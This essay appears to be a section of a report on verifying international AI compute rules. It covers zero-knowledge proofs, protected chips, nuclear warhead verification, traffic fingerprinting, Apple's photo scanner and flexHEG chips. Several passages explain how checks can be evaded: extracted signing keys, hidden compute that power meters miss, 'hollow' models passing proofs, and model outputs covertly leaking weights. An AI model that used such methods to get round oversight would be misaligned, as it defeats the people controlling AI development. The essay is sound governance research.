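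Daily commitments still show when a run began and ended, unless the developer also sends them on days when nothing is running. The answer to a compliance check can also reveal a lot if the rule is narrow. Confirming that a run stayed under 10^26 reveals little, but confirming that it fell between 6.1 and 6.3 × 10^25 reveals nearly the exact figure. An inspectorate that may ask again with different limits can halve the range each time, so ten questions narrow a range of 10^26 to about 10^23. To prevent this, the law would have to fix one limit per run and control who can change it.

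### Proving a statement without showing why

The trusted computer in step 3 is hard to build because each side will suspect the other of tampering with it. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need for one. It is a protocol that lets one party convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains zero-knowledge proof with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles, say 37, and wants to convince Bob that the numbers match without revealing them. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. If every pair matches, Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. Bob counts 8,449 marbles in each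 bucket and accepts that the bags held the same number.

A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties, and this one has them all:

- Completeness means that an honest prover passes. If the bags match and Alice follows the steps, Bob accepts.
- Soundness means that a false claim almost always fails. If the bags hold 37 and 40 marbles, Alice has to rig a pair of buckets to hide the difference, and Bob leaves that pair uncounted only one time in ten.
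- Zero knowledge means that Bob learns nothing beyond the claim. The number 8,449 is mostly Alice's random marbles, and he could have made up a number like it himself.

If they repeat the game n times with fresh buckets, a cheating Alice goes undetected with probability (1/10)^n, which is one in a thousand after three rounds and one in a million after six. With only two pairs of buckets, the probability would be (1/2)^n, and Bob would need ten rounds to get it below one in a thousand.

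The bucket version reveals a little information. If Bob knows that Alice never starts with more than 10,000 marbles and he counts 10,030, he knows each bag holds at least 30. Computers avoid this by using numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock.

The marbles prove that two numbers are equal, but the training rule requires proof that one number is less than another. A developer can prove this by also committing to the unused amount. Say the limit is 100 units and the run used 62, which leaves 38. The developer writes 38 in binary, as 0100110, and commits to each digit separately. It then proves, without revealing the 62 or the 38 to the inspectorate, that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the used and unused amounts add up to 100. If the run had used 130 units, the unused amount would be −30, which seven binary digits can't represent.

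The developer can do all this in a single message by computing the checker's "random" choices from a fingerprint of its own commitments. But it could then try millions of times in private until a false proof passed, so these proofs need a much smaller chance of error than Bob would accept, typically around one in 2^128.

### Why nobody proves a whole training run

It takes very little time to prove that a few numbers stay under a limit, but far more computation to prove that they truthfully describe how the developer trained the model, because the proof has to cover every multiplication. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that AI chips are fast because they use short, approximate numbers, while proofs need exact numbers of up to about 256 bits. A proof must also account for every intermediate result. For one step of fine-tuning (adjusting an already trained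 model) with 7 billion parameters, the software had to allocate about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, one layer at a time.

According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same factor applied to a $100 million training run, the proof would cost about $100 billion. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that training is harder to prove than ordinary use of a model because it is long and often randomised, and because each step depends on the last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cryptographic proof of training as still needing research and development.

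Proofs about using a finished model are much closer to being practical. An earlier system took almost 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens (word fragments). The company Attestable has since reached 53 tokens a second on one chip with a model more than twice as large, which could be fast enough to keep up with a chatbot. The systems make different technical choices, so comparing their speeds gives only a rough measure of progress.

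A developer can therefore sometimes prove something about the finished model without proving how it was trained. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor first announces what it will measure and which scores will pass. The auditor reveals the test questions only after the developer has committed to the model, so the developer can't train the model on them. The developer then proves what score the committed model gets. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, and checking took under half a second. The computation required doesn't depend on how long the training lasted.

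This protocol suits a rule about safety tests, though it reveals slightly more than compliance because the auditor learns the model's score as well as whether it passed. The protocol can't show how much computing power was used to train the model, so it doesn't help with the 10^26 rule.

### Protected chips

A trusted execution environment is faster. It is a protected area of a chip that runs code its owner can't read or alter, and can report which code it ran. Engineers call that report attestation:

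1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes the means to check its signatures.
2. The developer and the inspectorate agree on a short program that reads the logs, adds up the operations and outputs one bit. Both compute the program's fingerprint.
3. The inspectorate sends a new random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old report.
4. The chip runs the program, then signs its fingerprint, the random number and the answer.
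5. The inspectorate checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its own.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys what governments could do with such features. Chips could report how much computing power and what data a run used, how many chips were connected, and roughly where they were. An auditor could also test a model without holding its weights. Some of this would need only software changes on existing hardware. Scher and Thiergart add that the protected area could show that the model under test is the one the developer trained or released, provided the code and weights match.

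The inspectorate has to trust the signing key, though, and the chip sits in the developer's building. Researchers with physical access have broken the protection on some commercial chips. If a developer extracts a key, it can sign any report, and the inspectorate will see a valid signature.

A company that faces fines and whistleblowers at home may decide that tampering isn't worth the risk. A hostile state has years of private access, good laboratories and no court to fear. It also has reason to distrust the chips. Most leading AI chips come from American designers, so China would have to believe that no American agency had asked for a hidden function. O'Gara and colleagues call for tamper protection that could withstand even state attackers. Until somebody builds and tests it, rival governments shouldn't rely on attestation alone, though attestation could be useful inside one country.

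### Red and green lights for plutonium

This problem is older in arms control. An inspector could confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would also reveal much about how to build one. Engineers responded with information barriers, which take the measurement inside a closed unit and show the inspector only a pass or fail light.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such checks from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Laboratories continued the work after political support faded. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov built a system called AVNG. According to *Testing the AVNG*, its lights showed whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. *AVNG system demonstration* describes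 how the laboratory used several kilograms of plutonium to demonstrate the system to a joint American and Russian audience in June 2009. An open mode displayed all the data from unclassified samples, so that visitors could see the system working before they had to rely on the lights alone.

Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. Their *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports the results. They tested the barrier on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again in 2014. It could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but they had not yet worked out how to interpret a green light when it measured an unknown object in the field.

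An exercise they held in 2010 shows why that is hard. For security reasons, the hosts wouldn't describe how they had built the storage container, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the seals would hold or whether something in the container could fool the detector.

Each side also has to trust the device. The host must be sure that it can't leak secrets (certification), and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged the light (authentication). A host that keeps the device between visits has plenty of time to rig it, and an inspector who takes it apart might learn or add something. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that a digital barrier may contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

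Kowitt and colleagues built a circuit with no digital chips in the measuring path. It has about 500 ordinary parts, each around a centimetre across, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. An inspector can X-ray the parts or cut some open. The circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium hoax while showing only two neutron counts. A malicious supplier could still substitute a part, and the researchers leave the detector, its power supply and its cables for later work.

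### Testing a warhead without measuring it

If a light shows that a box holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, a cheat also knows exactly how much to leave in it. Glaser and colleagues therefore proposed comparing each warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real, perhaps one that inspectors pick from a deployed missile. They designed the comparison so that nobody records the secret image. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), published in *Nature*, describes a fuller version of their proposal and reports simulated results.

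In a later form of the test, a neutron beam passes through the object into detectors, where the neutrons form tiny bubbles. Suppose the beam alone would produce 1,200 bubbles in a detector, and the reference warhead blocks enough neutrons to leave 700. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads that detector with 500 bubbles. Behind an identical warhead, the beam adds 700, for a total of 1,200, give or take about 35 from random noise. Every other detector also shows about 1,200, so an inspector learns nothing from the picture that she couldn't have predicted. If someone has swapped some of the plutonium for a material that lets through enough neutrons to form 900 bubbles, that detector shows 1,400.

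The host could cheat by preloading the detectors to match a fake. To deter this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the reference and which on the test item. A host with one fake and one matching preload has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. After five rounds, the chance of going undetected is about 3%, and slides by Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95%.

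In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried this with real neutrons, seven detectors, and aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. An identical arrangement of cubes gave the flat result they expected, and they clearly detected three of four fakes. In the fourth, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, and the result was one that chance would produce about 1.3% of the time. They thought this called for repeated tests or a stricter standard.

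Their calculations also show that a single round can miss cheating. With ten items and a test that misses a mismatched fake 10% of the time, a cheating host has up to a 19% chance of escaping detection. The promise of secrecy covers only honest hosts, because a host whose fake doesn't match its preload reveals some of the difference, which should discourage cheating.

A second physical test, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2019, hides the warhead behind a filter of unknown thickness. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* states that inspectors can infer the combined mass of the warhead and filter, which gives them an upper bound on the warhead's mass. A thicker filter makes that bound less useful.

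No treaty has used any of these methods to verify a warhead. American and Russian agreements concentrated on missiles and bombers, which are easier to count and reveal fewer secrets. New START, the last of these agreements, expired in February 2026. The Sarov device had worked in front of both governments in 2009, so better engineering alone probably wouldn't have been enough to get these methods into a treaty.

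### Six ways to check AI

Researchers on AI verification have combined these ideas with less technical ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers for overseeing thousands of AI chips over several months:

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Records that AI chips keep of their own work | Most detailed view | States must trust the suppliers and may have to replace insecure chips |
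| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Engineers can fit some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar signals, plus repeats of declared work | Also fits existing chips | Repeating the work probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who report violations | Nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
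| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted messages | One state may be able to do it alone | Others can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but states could probably get around the three technical ones until research advances a good deal. Their suggestions for guarding against abuse include leaving small-scale computing alone, vetting the taps and sensors thoroughly, and requiring several parties to approve any action if a verification tool can also shut chips down.

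Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed in 2024 still needed years of research. They considered one type of secure processor especially promising, because engineers could probably design and test it in under two years and then retrofit it to existing AI chips.

Another promising method is cruder and reveals very little. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside data, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to watch the cables but would never see any code. This is probably feasible with minor changes to existing technology, though it would also stop permitted training on those chips.

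Power meters are weaker evidence than one might expect. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a perfect meter would fail to rule out if the operator tried to deceive it. In the worst case it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, which is possible because an operator can run hidden work in a faster number format. An actual cheating schedule hid at least 41%. When inspectors could also repeat the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the upper bound fell to 5.9%. At that level, seventeen data centres could still hide about one data centre's worth of computing between them.

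Kimpson and colleagues also report that tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips doesn't exist yet, and that an operator can pass some zero-knowledge checks with few resources by using a "hollow" model.

### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., June 2026) proposes a design intended to avoid the need for a trusted computer, a source of problems in other designs. A device on every cable that carries data between a group of AI chips and the outside world fingerprints all the traffic and sends the inspectorate only the fingerprints. The developer stores the data. Later the inspectorate picks some fingerprints, and the developer sends the matching data to a separate secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspectors.

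The developer and the inspectorate each bring their own processors and watch the other's through passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide a beam of light and run no software. The developer can confirm that only fingerprints leave, and the inspectorate can confirm that the developer hasn't altered them.

The device also has to replace some technical values in the traffic with random ones, because a developer could use the original values to smuggle out messages. Neither side may choose the random numbers alone, so each commits to a number before they both reveal them and combine the digits. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side is honest. For example, if one side committed to 1011 and the other to 0110, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever the digits differ.

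The inspectorate needn't check much of the traffic. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, regardless of the total volume of data.

The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. Small, legitimate variations in a model's word choices could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Developers could prevent most of this leakage by making models give exactly reproducible answers, which some models can already do under fixed conditions.

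Nobody has tested the complete design in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point to existing network equipment that works at such speeds, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Even a finished version would only make it hard to send the results of a secret computation out through the cables. Other methods would be needed to show that no such computation took place, and guards would have to make sure there was no hidden radio link.

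### Checks that need an expert

Adding up operations is an ordinary calculation, but checking a rule such as "this model can't help an amateur make a dangerous virus" requires consulting an expert or running an experiment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that there is no general zero-knowledge method for checks that depend on such outside answers, even if the checker has plenty of time.

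The paper's example is a company that claims its secret molecule passes a set of laboratory tests. A dishonest company could follow the proof procedure perfectly using invented test results. The checker can catch this only by asking the laboratory about the molecule, which requires knowing what the molecule is. The paper's proof models the laboratory's answers as random and unpredictable, so the result may not apply to particular checks with more structure. The result also covers debate, a proposed form of AI oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

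Chiesa and colleagues showed that the problem can be avoided if the laboratory signs each answer. The company can then prove that the laboratory signed its answers and that they meet the rule, without revealing the molecule. For an AI inspectorate, the signer might be a panel of biologists who judge a model's answers. The panel would see the questions sent to it, and everyone would have to trust it to sign only honest judgements. A minister who wanted a particular result would have good reason to pressure the panel, so its members would need the same protection as those of an independent board.

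### The run that nobody declared

A developer that used 62 units on its declared run can truthfully prove that the run stayed under 100, even if it also used 300 units on an undeclared run. The proof covers only the records the developer submitted, and cryptography cannot extend it to records the developer left out.

Inspectors can partly close this gap in data centres they know about by accounting for all the chips' time, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify what the chips did for 97% of that time, the remaining 216,000 chip-hours could supply about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 0.3% of the limit. But 30 such sites would have enough unverified time in a year for a run above the 10^26 limit, if their owners could combine it.

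Unknown sites are harder to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden chips will become unworkable before other parts of enforcement do, as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. It cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China in general. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and between hundreds of thousands and a few million chips have no known owner.

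Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power around 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. A government willing to wait that long might therefore complete a forbidden run in a building that satellites could miss.

New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory those processors need. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and would then have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. But this would require a register of who owns every AI chip in the world and where it is. The inspectorate would have to protect the register with split keys,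 logged searches and limits on use, because a zero-knowledge proof about one run does not hide the register's contents.

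## Who can change the rule being checked

The technical checks described so far hide a developer's data from the inspectorate, but they can enforce whatever rule they are given. Suppose a protected chip compares fingerprints to confirm that a company's training data contains none of 500 files on making dangerous viruses. If a later minister adds the fingerprint of a banned book to the list, the same chip will identify companies that trained on that book. The inspectorate still won't see their data, so the privacy protection will remain intact even though the check is now being used for censorship.

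Anyone who can edit the list, the limit or the code can repurpose the check without breaking any cryptography. Apple faced this problem in 2021 with a photo scanner.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would look for known images of child sexual abuse among photos on their way to iCloud, its online storage service. Other companies already scanned photos on their own servers. Apple (2021) promised in a security review that its version would reveal nothing about photos that didn't match. It was meant to work like this:

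1. Child-safety organisations supply "perceptual hashes" of known illegal images. Unlike an ordinary fingerprint, a perceptual hash stays the same if somebody resizes or crops the picture.
2. Apple keeps only the hashes that organisations under at least two different governments have submitted independently. It encrypts this list and ships it inside the operating system.
3. The phone compares each photo with the list during upload and attaches an encrypted "safety voucher". The phone itself can't tell whether the photo matched.
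4. Apple's servers can open the matching vouchers only once an account has passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. They then get a low-resolution copy of each matching photo.
5. A second, independent hash rechecks those copies, and an Apple employee looks at them. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation, which works with the police.

Phones would also mix in dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count an account's matches below the threshold. According to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*, Apple first planned to use hashes from a single American organisation, then added the second country and published the threshold after people objected.

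The threshold mainly protects against accidental matches. In Apple's tests, 3 of 100 million ordinary photos matched the list by accident. Apple assumed a much higher rate, one in a million, and wanted the chance of wrongly flagging an account to be below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, if accidental matches are independent, an account would need about 5.8 million photos to reach a one-in-a-trillion chance with a threshold of 30 matches. With a threshold of one, an account with 10,000 photos would have a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged.

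### What the critics said

*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes this kind of scanner with a short formula. It flags a photo X if

D(P(X), c) ≤ t for at least one c in C

where P computes the hash, D measures how far apart two hashes are, t is the largest distance that counts as a match, and C is the list of forbidden hashes. Nothing in the formula refers to child abuse. With a different C, the same code would find photos of a protest.

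In *Bugs in our Pockets*, fourteen security researchers argued that only policy decisions would stop such a scanner from looking for other images, and that one software update could extend it to text or video (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They pointed out that the EU, Britain and Australia already had laws that could force companies to retarget existing scanners.

They doubted that Apple's safeguards would survive this pressure. Apple could drop the two-government rule in one country or everywhere, or lower the threshold of 30 matches. Governments can also cooperate to satisfy the rule. If Russia and Belarus both submitted the same hashes, Apple would have to accept them or redefine what counts as a separate jurisdiction. Apple had already given way to governments on other matters. It moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company's control and removed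 an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

An attacker might even trick honest organisations into listing the hash of an unrelated picture. The attacker could alter an illegal image until its hash matched that of a famous protest photo, then make sure the organisations found it. They would correctly add the illegal image to their lists, and phones would then match the protest photo too. This was plausible, because within 48 hours of the publication of Apple's hashing code, anonymous programmers had made several pairs of different pictures with matching hashes.

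Apple's best reply was that its human reviewers would not report a protest photo, so secretly changing the list would achieve nothing unless somebody also coerced the reviewers. Apple would also ship the same list to every phone and publish its fingerprint, so that no government could have a special list sent to one dissident. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) answers "No" to whether governments could force Apple to add other images, and says the company would refuse.

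These replies deal well with secret tampering by outsiders, but they are less convincing against a government that passes a law or threatens to ban iPhones, because Apple controls the list, the threshold and the reviewers' instructions. The published fingerprint would show that the list had changed, but not which pictures were new. The technology blog Educated Guesswork noted that Apple could also replace the second hash, which ran on its servers, without changing anyone's phone software. That ability is useful after an attack, but outsiders who inspected phones wouldn't notice the change.

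In 2009 China ordered computer makers to install a program called Green Dam on new PCs. According to Abelson and colleagues, its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities.

Apple postponed its scanner and dropped it in December 2022. The following August, Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, urged the company to reconsider, arguing that the plan could have removed millions of abuse images from iCloud while respecting users' privacy. Apple (2023) replied that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves and invite demands to search for other material. It also asked, as its critics had earlier, how users could know that nobody had "reconfigured" the tool to look for political activity.

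Apple never switched the scanner on, so there is no record of a government trying to misuse it. Withdrawing the scanner removed that risk, but also removed a way to find images of real victims.

### Proving things about a secret list

Publishing the list would make changes easy to spot, but child-safety organisations can't legally publish the images, and offenders could use the hashes to learn which pictures to avoid or alter. Scheffler and Mayer (2023) explain in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that users therefore can't readily check that a service detects only what it claims to detect.

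Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed cryptographic methods that would let the public check some properties of a list without seeing it. Kulshrestha and Mayer had published a scanner of their own in 2021 and later became wary of seeing it used. The new methods would let a service:

- prove that named outside groups had approved the list;
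- prove that a particular lawful picture was not on it;
- eventually notify users whose photos had matched by mistake.

These proofs would make quiet misuse harder. A newspaper could ask for proof that its best-known photo of a massacre was not on the list, and a refusal would be suspicious. But the misuse is only exposed if somebody asks about a photo that is on the list. Suppose there are 10 million photos the public might worry about, and an official secretly adds 100 of them, all of protests, to the list. If people request proofs for 1,000 of the 10 million, chosen at random, they have only about a 1% chance of asking about one of the 100.

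No proof can show that every entry on the list is illegal, because that is a judgement about pictures the public can't see. Proof of approval shows that the groups signed the list, but not that they looked carefully or that no government pressured them. By the time a late notification arrives, someone at the company may already have looked at the photo. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it.

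*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google, focuses on recording who changed what. The organisation that adds an entry to the blocklist has to sign it, each phone can check that it has the same list as every other phone, and auditors can reconstruct all past versions. A user whose file is wrongly blocked can take the proof to a judge or a journalist. Thomas and colleagues assume that list-keepers may cheat but don't want to be caught. That assumption fits an official who fears exposure fairly well, but not a government that openly orders a new category to be blocked.

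An AI inspectorate with a secret list of dangerous virus files could use all of these methods. Biologists in several countries could sign each entry, and a publisher could demand proof that its books were not on the list.

### A chip that accepts new rules

Rules for AI will have to change more often than a ban on known images. *Memo* (2024), a short proposal on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, describes "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG, which would allow this without replacing the chips. It puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a sealed case:

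1. A developer's program has to pass through the second processor before the AI chip can run it.
2. The second processor works out, for example, how many operations the program needs. It can also use a secure clock, the AI chip's performance counters, messages from other chips and possibly its location.
3. It compares this information with rules stored in its firmware, the software built into the device.
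4. If the program complies, the AI chip runs it. If sensors detect tampering, the device permanently destroys itself, for instance with a tiny incendiary charge.

The rules could limit the size of a training run, forbid certain data, require safety tests during training or demand a current licence. According to the memo, governments wouldn't need a central register of chips or even human inspectors, because the device checks compliance locally. That would remove some of the records an overseer would be most tempted to repurpose.

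However, the memo also calls for "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers", and a new controller would want the same flexibility. A processor that can enforce many different future safety rules can also enforce a rule against training on a particular newspaper, or one that exempts the president's friends. The sealed case doesn't prevent this, because it only protects against tampering with the device, and anyone with valid signatures can change the rule without tampering.

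Most of the protection depends on who signs the updates. The memo suggests requiring several parties to sign firmware after a decision by several governments, but doesn't name them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 survey of hardware methods, describes a later version in which all or a majority of a fixed group of governments would have to approve operating licences. The survey rates shared control over training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled how to store the keys, how to choose the signatories, or what to do if a signatory doesn't respond.

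The memo expressed hope for working prototypes by the end of 2025, but the survey still lists flexHEG as needing research. The survey cites one estimate that on-chip metering, a related feature, would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years before enough chips have it.

### What a new controller could do

The survey sorts 20 mechanisms into seven that monitor computing, six that verify claims about it and seven that enforce rules. To judge the risk of repurposing, it is more useful to ask whether a chip only reports, restricts what its owner can do, or lets somebody else switch it off. This table ranks them from least to most useful to a new controller:

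| What the chip does | What a new controller could do with it | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its location | Map where the chips are | Near-term, using software |
| Reports how much work it does | See who is training large models, and perhaps ask about other work | Needs research |
| Restricts the size of a job or the links between chips | Lower the limit until chosen users can't train | Counting operations needs research, and link limits on the chip are speculative |
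| Stops without a valid licence | Shut down any owner's chips, or threaten to | Needs research, and is politically speculative |

Off-switches come last partly because they are so easy to abuse. In one design in the survey, thousands of small circuits across the chip each need a fresh licence to keep working, so a controller could punish a company just by not renewing its licence. In another, an expired licence cuts the chip to 1% of its normal performance. Ten thousand of the circuits in the first design, at 40,000 transistors each, would use 400 million transistors, only 0.5% of the total on an Nvidia H100, though the survey says that protecting them properly would probably take more.

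The ranking assumes that the controller can change the rules. A new controller gains less from a limit fixed permanently in the chip than from a report that anyone with the signing keys can redesign. Reports can also do lasting harm, because nobody can take back a map of data centres once a foreign air force has a copy.

### Tracking exported chips

Governments may start by checking where chips are, because the American ban on selling advanced chips to China is hard to enforce after a sale. A server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies to a Tokyo server within that time can't be in Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less, because a poor connection can also cause delays. The survey cites an estimate that a network of several dozen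 servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days. The department would also study further features, including ways to change how a chip functions if someone has acquired it illegally. The bill could therefore lead from chips that report their location to chips that somebody can disable. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks, but Congress had not passed the bill by the end of that year.

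China reacted before any such law existed. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, compared the idea to the Clipper chip and wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches either and never should, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

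Nvidia has a commercial interest in objecting because it wants to sell chips in China, but its objection is still reasonable. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had built location software that customers could choose to install. Reber had made a similar distinction between a tool that the owner controls and one that somebody else controls. A law could give somebody else control of the software without any change to its code.

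Supporters also have a good case. The survey points out that export controls depend on officials being able to tell where chips go after a sale, but don't give them a way to do so. If officials could check, they might approve sales to countries they now refuse for fear of smuggling. The flexHEG memo adds that punishing a violation may be pointless if the violation has already caused a catastrophe.

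That supports a narrow location check better than it supports remote disabling. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants with their governments' consent and can't shut them down remotely, and few countries would buy chips that the US government could turn off. American companies also have reason to worry about remote disabling. In June 2026, US officials used export controls in an unprecedented way against Anthropic's models. With licensed chips, officials might not have needed the company's cooperation.

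### Slowing down a change of rule

The surest way to stop someone from changing a rule is to build it into the chip's circuits. A chip with a fixed limit of 10^26 operations per run would keep that limit under every later government. But if developers halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched in three years by one that takes 1.25 × 10^25, which is below the limit. Correcting the limit would mean replacing the chips, which takes years.

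Publishing each rule takes much less time. Chips could reject any firmware whose fingerprint was missing from a public log, so that nobody could send special rules to one company's machines. French and Dutch police once used the trusted update server of Encrochat, a phone network popular with drug dealers, to send out a doctored version of its app. They had a good reason, but a repressive government could use the same method. But publication also helps evaders, who can read exactly what the chips check for. If the inspectorate discovers a new way to hide a training run, it may have to reveal the discovery to act on it.

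A compulsory delay between publication and installation, such as 30 days, gives companies and courts time to object, but it also leaves known gaps open during that time. Abelson and colleagues note that filters may need new lists daily when opponents adapt quickly, as spammers do. The law could allow urgent updates that expire after 14 days and can't be renewed unless they go through the normal process. Somebody outside the inspectorate should check that a "security fix" doesn't contain a new rule.

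Requiring signatures from several states to change the rule protects best against one bad government, provided that the states are independent. It is probably also the slowest remedy. If a dangerous technique spreads within days, diplomats may not agree on new wording in time.

The designers also have to decide what happens when the states disagree. If licences expire as a safeguard against abuse, any state that can block a renewal can shut down everyone's chips. It would be safer to keep the old rule in force until enough states agree on a new one, even though a state that benefits from a loophole could then keep it open.

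The example inspectorate could combine these remedies by fixing the boundaries in hardware and allowing adjustments within them. The signatories might set the limit between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, after 30 days' public notice, but no update could set it below 10^25. Engineers could connect the compliance processor only to an operation counter, a clock and the circuit that stops an oversized run, so no later firmware could read the training data. A new controller who obtained every key could still interfere with the largest developers, but not with a university or a newspaper.

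This would give up much of the flexibility that the flexHEG memo proposes. If somebody learned to train a dangerous model with 10^24 operations, the chips couldn't stop the training, and the inspectorate would have to find the developer and go to a judge.
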